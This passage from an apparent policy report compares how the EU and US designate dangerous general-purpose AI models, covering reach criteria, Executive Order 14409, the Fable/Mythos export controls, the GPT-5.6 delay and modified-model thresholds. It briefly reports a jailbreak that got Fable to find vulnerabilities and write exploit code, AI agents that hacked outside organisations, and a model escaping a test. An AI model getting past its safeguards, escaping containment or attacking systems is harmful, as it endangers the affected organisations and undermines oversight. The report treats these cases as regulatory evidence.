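A model far from the frontier can also do harm if enough people rely on it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study in the JRC collection, describes how. A chatbot affects what information its users read and how that information is framed. If it favours one political party, repeats stereotypes or gets climate science wrong, the effect on each person is small, but the combined effect on millions of people could shift what a society believes.

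Röttger and colleagues think these harms are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, because reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe. They also think the harms are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic ones are.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Someone who reads an article that a model wrote doesn't count, since otherwise every internet user would be within reach of every major model. Each company that offers access to a model would report monthly how many users sent the model more than a set number of requests, and the authority would add up the figures. Small hosts would be exempt. They reject surveys because people may know that they use ChatGPT but rarely know which model is answering them. Download counts are also unsuitable because they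 don't show how many people use a model or whether those people live in the EU.

Suppose Model D is a mediocre open model. One app that runs on it has 2.5 million monthly users in the EU, another has 1.5 million, and 20 small services have 200,000 each. No company sees more than 2.5 million users, but the model has up to 8 million, depending on how many people use more than one service. Röttger and colleagues leave the threshold open but expect it to be in the millions, so Model D might qualify. The annex's threshold of 10,000 business users is much lower, and it counts businesses that could use the model, even if they don't.

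The legal basis for designating Model D is uncertain. One recital treats high-impact capabilities and reach as alternatives, which supports Röttger and colleagues' argument that the act allows the Commission to consider reach. But the act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, and a recital can't override a definition. If the Commission designated a model for its reach alone, the developer would have a good argument in court. The Commission would have a stronger legal position if it used reach to decide a case where the evidence on capability was close.

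It is also unclear how much the upper tier's duties would help. Protecting Model D's files from theft, for example, would not reduce its political bias. Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the duties are general enough to cover bias, and that developers could report tests for it alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. But they acknowledge that a reach criterion would burden more developers, could distract from the most serious risks, and would require the regulator to have expertise in social harms as well as security.

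The Digital Services Act already serves much of this purpose for the biggest chatbots. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must now assess ChatGPT's effects on elections and minors, among other things, pay for a yearly outside audit, and give approved researchers access to data. These duties fit the risks of wide use better than the AI Act's do. However, they apply only to individual services with more than 45 million monthly users, and none of the services that run on Model D would come close to that number. A reach criterion in the AI Act would add most for models like this one, whose users are spread over many apps.

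### No designations and no list so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission has not announced any designation under Article 51(1)(b) or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. Its August notice on enforcement names no designated model, and its web pages on the two articles link to guidelines but not to a list.

The list should also include models that entered the tier through their training compute, so a lack of models can't explain why it is missing. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes a year in which developers of the most advanced models, most of whom have signed the code of practice, provided information and took part in discussions. The act allows the Commission to protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, but sets no date for the first version. Until it appears, a company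 that builds on someone else's model has to ask the developer which tier the model is in.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The upper tier's duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model to test it, and require the developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August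 2027 to comply, so designating one of them today would have little immediate effect.

The AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases that the dialogues don't resolve. It held such talks throughout the first year, when it had no other option, and sees them as a way to answer developers' questions as well as to check compliance. The Commission accepts that some duties are too complex for every developer to have met in full from the first day. Talking first is reasonable because testing methods are still unsettled, and a developer may share more in a conversation than in reply to a formal demand. But outsiders can't see what the two sides agree. The dialogues are also less useful for a model like Model C, because its developer has no upper-tier duties to discuss until the Commission designates the model.

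In late August, in addition to holding talks, the AI Office sent requests for information about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The office was still reviewing the answers in October and had not named the companies or found any violation.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The Commission counts internal use of a model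 as a market release if, for example, that use is essential to a service the company sells in the EU. The Commission might therefore be unable to designate a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research.

### Fairness and speed

The procedure is fair to developers in several ways. The Commission has to justify each decision with evidence about one model, a court can review the decision, and the developer can later get its model removed from the list. Designating one model adds no burden for other small developers. Lowering the compute threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered Model C much sooner, but it would also have covered every harmless model of the same size.

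The Commission has yet to complete this procedure, so how long it takes in practice is unknown. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act is a rough comparison. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users over the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission still took until the end of August to designate it, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. Designation under the AI Act is unlikely to be faster, because the Commission must weigh seven criteria, most of which have no numerical threshold.

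A wait of that length is tolerable for bias in a popular model, which does harm gradually. It is much worse for a model that can find software flaws, especially if anyone can download it. The Commission could save time by monitoring strong models below the threshold itself instead of waiting for an alert. Lawmakers could also set a deadline for deciding whether to act on the scientific panel's alerts, similar to the one in the July amendments, which give the AI Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a complaint about certain AI systems.

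## Individual designation by the US government in 2026

The US government has acted against named models much faster than the EU procedure is likely to allow. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their release. It used export-control law, although ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a separate, voluntary way to identify dangerous models.

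### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The process was to include a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies were to consult the White House and the Commerce Department on both.

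A developer that takes part can:

1. Ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
2. If it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The period of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before everyone else. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and the final order has no criteria for choosing the partners.

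The order's wording is somewhat unclear about what the NSA's director decides. The director makes "such a determination", which grammatically refers to where the threshold lies. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director also decides whether a given model crosses the threshold. This reading is more practical, because someone has to compare each model's results with the threshold and the order gives that job to nobody else.

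Designation does not oblige a developer to do anything. Section 3(c) bars using the section to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required licences this way, because the order cites no existing statute that would allow it and Congress had not passed a new one.

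The scheme is a hybrid of a category and individual designation. The threshold is general, but developers can't check their own models against it because the benchmark is secret. They could have done so with the test scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed. The NSA may be applying the same tests and cutoff to every model, in which case equally capable models would get the same result, but outsiders can't verify this.

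The order's criterion is also limited to cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model whose main danger was biological. Officials can test a model that is already on sale, but the order gives them no way to examine an unreleased one unless the developer volunteers it.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their later versions, the two shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

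Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its other models available.

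Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

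If Anthropic is right, the gap Amazon found in the safeguards gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

The administration maintains that it acted on its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. In July, members of a House committee asked him about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the department's testing centre, CAISI, was responsible for assessing models.

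Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but it doesn't say when they reached that view. If it was before 12 June, their assessment doesn't explain the letter well. If it was afterwards, Lutnick may have acted on early evidence that later testing made less worrying, which would be a reasonable way to handle an emergency. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the assessment.

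Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could again provide Mythos to organisations on an attached list, but Fable stayed restricted.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked it in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

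Mythos returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government had approved its users. A capability benchmark could not have produced that sequence, since the two products share a model and would get the same score. In practice, the department looked at who could use the model and how well its safeguards worked. That approach is closer to the tiers of expected harm that Caputo and colleagues propose than to the threshold in the executive order.

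### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for particular exports. Kessler told the committee that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This helps explain how the Commerce Department moved so fast.

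The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

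The law firm accepts that the models' reported abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign person.

It is also doubtful that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's files stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau issued opinions that treated remote use of software as not subject to export controls. A bill in Congress would extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power.

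Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the case with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though an expert can reconstruct some of the human-readable program from it. According to the essay, the department will probably base its argument on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation transfers some of a model's ability, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of it. However, this argument would justify limits on competing laboratories much better than it would a ban on ordinary customers.

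One such customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on whether they were lawful. Without a ruling, the department could use the same legal theory against another model.

### The request to delay GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

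OpenAI agreed. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published the next day, announced a preview for "a small group of trusted partners" and said that the government knew who they were. OpenAI also argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

The administration thought a delay would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration approved customers case by case, but nobody outside the process knew what made a customer eligible.

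OpenAI's own risk tiers would not have required this. The company had judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, to be below its Critical level for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. The company planned to release it with safeguards, but the government wanted a slower release.

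Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent the following weeks in talks with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On 7 July, the company announced that it would release the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that description and told reporters that OpenAI didn't legally need permission.

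| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Three days after release | Before release |
| Legal form | Licence requirement | Licence requirement | Request |
| Who could use it during the restriction | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic until 26 June, then listed organisations | Approved partners |
| Time until access widened | 19 days | 14 days | 13 days |

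### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework at the start of August and went over it with invited companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only companies in the process would learn the details. A company therefore can't read the terms before it joins.

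The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as a review of certain models whose developers don't release their code. If so, the framework may not cover openly downloadable models, even though nobody can withdraw them after release. The description may be incomplete, because Protect Democracy was itself seeking the text.

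The two sides agreed in September on a narrower set of documents. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of them. It did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages, is the record that the government offered on the framework's legal authority.
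- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a "covered model". They run from 25 June to 17 September.

Officials were therefore approving partners about five weeks before the framework was finished, and were still doing so almost seven weeks afterward. The list doesn't name the models. The phrase "covered model" also doesn't prove that the NSA had made a formal designation, because Lutnick used almost the same words for Fable and Mythos in his letter about export controls. The models the NSA has designated, if any, are not publicly known.

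The government argues that releasing the records could cause grave damage to national security, and that the names of partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those claims. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a participating developer can still share its model with foreign governments. This would matter to a company such as Anthropic, which had the UK's AI Security Institute test Fable before its release.

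The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, reports that the testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. That might bring the centre more money and influence, but it would make it harder for the centre to contradict decisions the White House had already made.

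### What the government gains by naming models

The Commerce Department restricted Fable within three days of its release. The EU procedure took 25 weeks for Model C, an invented example, even when the AI Office noticed the model without outside help. An attacker with a model that finds software flaws could do a great deal of damage in 25 weeks. The US government also restricted GPT-5.6 before its public release, when a delay is most useful.

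Naming models also lets officials respond to what a model can do, whatever its training compute. A law based only on compute would miss a dangerous model below its threshold. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous capability is a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. The argument for the benchmark is persuasive, but it does less to support what happened in June, when the benchmark did not yet exist and the department was responding to a jailbreak.

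The June letter placed no duty on other developers, so startups did not have to calculate their training compute or hire lawyers to find out whether they were covered. The burden fell on Anthropic and its customers. By the company's account, it had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access to the model because of a rule about foreign nationals.

Some critics accept that the government needs a power of this kind. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner for the Center for American Progress, is hostile to the administration throughout, but he concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic also supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The disagreement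 is mostly about how the government should use the power and who should be able to check its use.

### Secret criteria and unequal treatment

Hickok explains that the government might want to classify the benchmark because adversaries who read it might work out which attacks the government can detect. A secret test is also harder to game. These are reasons to hide the test questions, but they don't obviously apply to the rest of the scheme. The government could publish how a developer applies, how long a decision takes and what makes an organisation a trusted partner without revealing any exploits. The EU publishes its seven criteria and its rules on reassessment.

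Developers can't plan releases around a secret threshold. Suppose a company intends to release a model on 1 October and thinks it may be near the threshold. If it asks and the NSA designates the model, the release could slip by 43 days, assuming the full 30 days of government access and then a partner stage as long as GPT-5.6's. If it doesn't ask and the government objects later, it could lose the model just after launch, as Anthropic did for 19 days. A cautious company would submit every model that might qualify, including harmless ones. Hickok adds that smaller companies and independent researchers can't know how the government set the threshold or whether it applies it consistently.

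People who study national security have also criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

The government may have treated Anthropic worse than other companies. According to Conner, the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision arbitrary and says it's hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market even though, if Anthropic's tests are right, it could do everything that Fable did in Amazon's report.

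The comparison with GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, but OpenAI had not yet released its model and had just seen what happened to Anthropic. To restrict Fable on 12 June, officials had to withdraw it from people who were already using it, which a request might not have achieved. Because the two cases differ in both timing and the company's relations with the White House, comparing them can't establish which factor led to the different treatment. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether the government held both models to the same standard.

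Conner also worries about who gets early access. He imagines an administration that secretly approves one political party as a trusted partner and refuses the other. He gives no evidence that this has happened, but argues that nobody outside would find out if it did.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

*What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that the order had created a preapproval system that was involuntary in practice. Conner reaches the same conclusion in both of his articles, arguing that the steps together amount to a licensing regime even though no single step created one.

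The description was literally true of Anthropic for 18 days, because the company needed a government licence to serve foreign users. Whether it was true of OpenAI depends on what would have happened if the company had refused. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

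Kessler's answer makes it difficult to call the framework voluntary for the leading companies. The framework is still looser than a licensing law, because nobody has to apply before releasing a model, and a developer unknown to officials can release one freely. The threat works only on companies the government is already watching, and it works because they can't predict when officials will carry it out.

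Conner wants Congress to replace this arrangement with a temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. Some members of the House committee also objected to making policy through private letters. Kessler told them he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

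## When a changed model counts as a new model

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By November, Anthropic had moved on to version 5.2 of both, so a rule that named only the original versions would already have been out of date. A category works better for new versions because the law automatically covers any that fit the description. But a compute threshold doesn't settle whether the compute used to train an old version counts towards the new one's total.

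### How one model turns into another

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of data, often to make it better at one kind of work. The original developer can do this, and so can anyone else who has the model's files. Some methods that need less computing power train a small number of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by learning from the teacher's outputs. Developers can also shrink a model directly by storing its parameters less precisely (quantisation) or by deleting some of them (pruning).

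Product names are a poor guide to whether a model is new. A company may replace the model behind a name without changing the name, or sell several sizes of model as one family. The sizes may come from separate training runs or from one large model, and customers often can't tell which.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025, JRC collection) classes better prompts, added tools and a chatbot's memory of its user as changes that do not alter the model itself. Such changes can still make a model more dangerous, so the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists new tools and more computation during use among the possible grounds for updating a model's risk report.

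### Counting the added compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the original developer differently from everyone else. For the original developer, a model begins with its large pre-training run and remains the same model however the developer later changes it, before or after release.

If a developer builds a simple chatbot and a much more capable reasoning model from the same pre-training run, the Commission counts them as one model.

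A developer that counts a changed version as the same model still has to reassess the risks. Under the code, if a deliberate change seriously weakens the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must finish a new assessment and update its report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Counting versions as one model mainly saves the developer from notifying the Commission again and starting a new set of documents.

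Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the guidelines set a threshold for the compute used in the modification, equal to one third of the compute used to train the original.

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold for a modified version to count as a new model is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tuned every parameter would need about 5.2 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, a third of what Meta used. If it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to notify the Commission and meet the upper tier's duties, because the guidelines presume that a new model made from a systemic-risk model also poses systemic risk. If it used 10^24 FLOP, less than 3 percent of the original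 compute, it would be far below the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of a legal threshold instead. The table includes Model C, the hypothetical coding model from the section on EU designation, as it stands before the Commission designates it.

| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the original compute | Line if it doesn't |
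|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Model C (3 × 10^24 FLOP) | 1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

For Model C, the threshold for counting a changed model as new is 30 times lower when the customer doesn't know the original training compute. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers responsible for much smaller changes.

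The European Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications today reach a third of the original model's compute, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

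The weakness of the one-third threshold is that small modifications can be dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them, and the same may be true of safeguards. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a small modification had created a new model, but the modifier would have had no numerical threshold for predicting that decision. Small changes can also add up. If one company adds 20 percent to a model's compute and a second company then adds another 20 percent, neither has exceeded the threshold, although together they have added more than a third.

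The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers fewer companies that modify models than the EU's rules do. It defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to modify a model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26. In the EU, the company exceeds the threshold of 4 × 10^25 and must meet the upper tier's duties. On the most natural reading of SB 53, it is not a frontier developer, because the compute it used itself is only half of California's threshold.

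### Distilled models and New York's amendment

A student model can inherit much of its teacher's ability even though its compute total leaves out most of the teacher's compute. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher with 200 billion parameters. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on that text and four trillion other tokens takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines count both of these steps but not the teacher's own training, so the student's total is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

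The total would be higher if the developer discarded most of the text, because the guidelines also count the compute used to generate discarded samples. Keeping only one token in ten would raise the compute for generating the teacher's text to 4 × 10^24 and the student's total to 4.6 × 10^24, which is still less than half the threshold. If the text were publicly available, the developer would not have to count the compute used to generate it.

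The guidelines don't settle whether a student model belongs to its teacher model's life cycle when the same company makes both. They list distillation among the techniques that make a model hard to delimit, which could support treating the two as one model. But excluding the teacher's training makes more sense if the student is a separate model. A developer with a highly capable student could use the second reading to stay out of the upper tier, unless the Commission designated the student individually.

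New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models explicitly. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the March 2026 amendments replaced that provision with California's wording and dropped a $100 million minimum on the cost of a model's training compute. The act now covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations even if its training compute cost less than $100 million, but it does not cover a distilled model trained with fewer operations.

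The amendment brought the act closer to California's and meant that New York no longer had to find out whose outputs a developer had trained on, which may be difficult when the teacher model belongs to a rival. But it also reopened a gap that the original act had closed. Maldonado argues that distillation and similar techniques give developers high capability without a large training run, so equally capable models can fall under different rules. She wants Congress to have federal experts write a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That definition would cover a distilled model with such capabilities, but someone would first have to test the model for them.

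### Comparing behaviour before and after

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running the same tests on the original and modified models and measuring how much the results differ. The EU AI Act already has a concept of "substantial modification", but it applies to high-risk AI systems and depends partly on a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

Its preferred measure uses a capability profile. Testers give the model tasks of increasing difficulty in four areas and record the level at which it succeeds half the time. They then add up the differences:

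distance = Σ |original level − new level|

The figures below are invented.

| Area | Original | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| **Distance from the original** | | **0.9** | **1.5** |

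The second update is 0.6 from the first, which puts it 1.5 from the original (0.9 plus 0.6). Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure partly because successive changes in the same direction add up. If a law set the limit at 1.0, neither update would count as a new model when compared only with the version before it, but the second would count when compared with the original. A regulator therefore has to fix the baseline as well as the limit, or a developer could change a model completely through small updates without it ever counting as new.

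The study's alternative measure compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right and choose the same option 80 percent of the time. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right on 64 percent of questions and pick the same wrong answer on about 1 percent, so their expected agreement is about 65 percent. The similarity score is therefore (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. A score of 1 would mean the models always chose the same option with complete confidence.

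The two measures can give different results. A modified model might give different answers but succeed equally often at each level of difficulty, which would leave its profile unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models do many kinds of work, and a broad measure depends less on the choice of questions. But they acknowledge that a profile may not show an improvement at a few specific tasks. For example, fine-tuning a model to design viruses might hardly change its general reasoning. Comparing answers to virology questions would be more likely to reveal the difference.

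A model can also become less safe without gaining or losing ability. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0 to 10.8 percent. The model might still have been able to recognise an emergency, in which case a capability profile would show little change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest also profiling how a model tends to behave, but leave the details to future work.

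They also leave the limit to policymakers and report no experiments, but they describe how a regulator could find less resource-intensive substitutes for testing. The regulator would modify several models to different degrees, for instance by quantising them to 8, 6 and then 4 bits per parameter, and measure how much each model's profile changed. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change, the regulator could set the limit in bits. Each common technique would need its own study. Compute would not be a useful measure for quantisation, which takes almost none.

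The Joint Research Centre says the collection's research informed the Commission's guidelines. The Commission nevertheless based its test for a new model on added compute, which anyone modifying a model can calculate before starting work.

### Letting the developer judge

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" but doesn't define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their binding frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but don't have to publish how they identify them.

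This approach can cover changes that a formula would miss, such as a new way of using tools. It also lets each large developer set its own threshold, as the EU code does with risk tiers. One company could publish a new report after any significant gain on a cyber test, while another could wait for a new training run. Anthropic supports the general principle that developers should update a model's system card if they substantially modify the model.

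The developer's discretion is less worrying here than it would be in deciding whether the law covers a company at all. A company that misjudges an update is still a frontier developer and still has the law's other duties. If the same vague phrase determined coverage, a wrong answer could remove all of those duties.

### Lighter duties for similar models

The EU code lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The comparison applies separately to each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on cyber offence but not on biological weapons.

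The developer first needs a safe reference model. The model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well. Under the code, it is presumed to know its own models well, but for anyone else's it needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the parameters. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

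It then has to show three things about the new model:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from measurement error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the two, including in their safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

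If a company's large model scores 62 and 71 percent on two cyber tests and its smaller model scores 55 and 66, the smaller model meets the benchmark condition. If further training on code raised its second score to 80 percent, it would probably fail that condition, however weak it was at everything else. Safeguards matter too. Claude Mythos 5 would presumably have matched its sibling Fable 5 on most capability tests, but its looser safeguards would have made it hard to describe as similarly safe.

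If a model qualifies for a given risk, it needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study the model. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates. The developer must still justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

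The rule makes a broad definition of "model" less burdensome, since weaker models related to a frontier model can stay in the upper tier without repeating all of its tests. But it relies heavily on lightweight benchmarks, which may not reveal a new danger. The developer also chooses the reference model and makes the first judgement, although the AI Office can question both.

### Naming a version or a family

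The first days of enforcement showed that outsiders can struggle to tell which models a document covers. The EU act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version.

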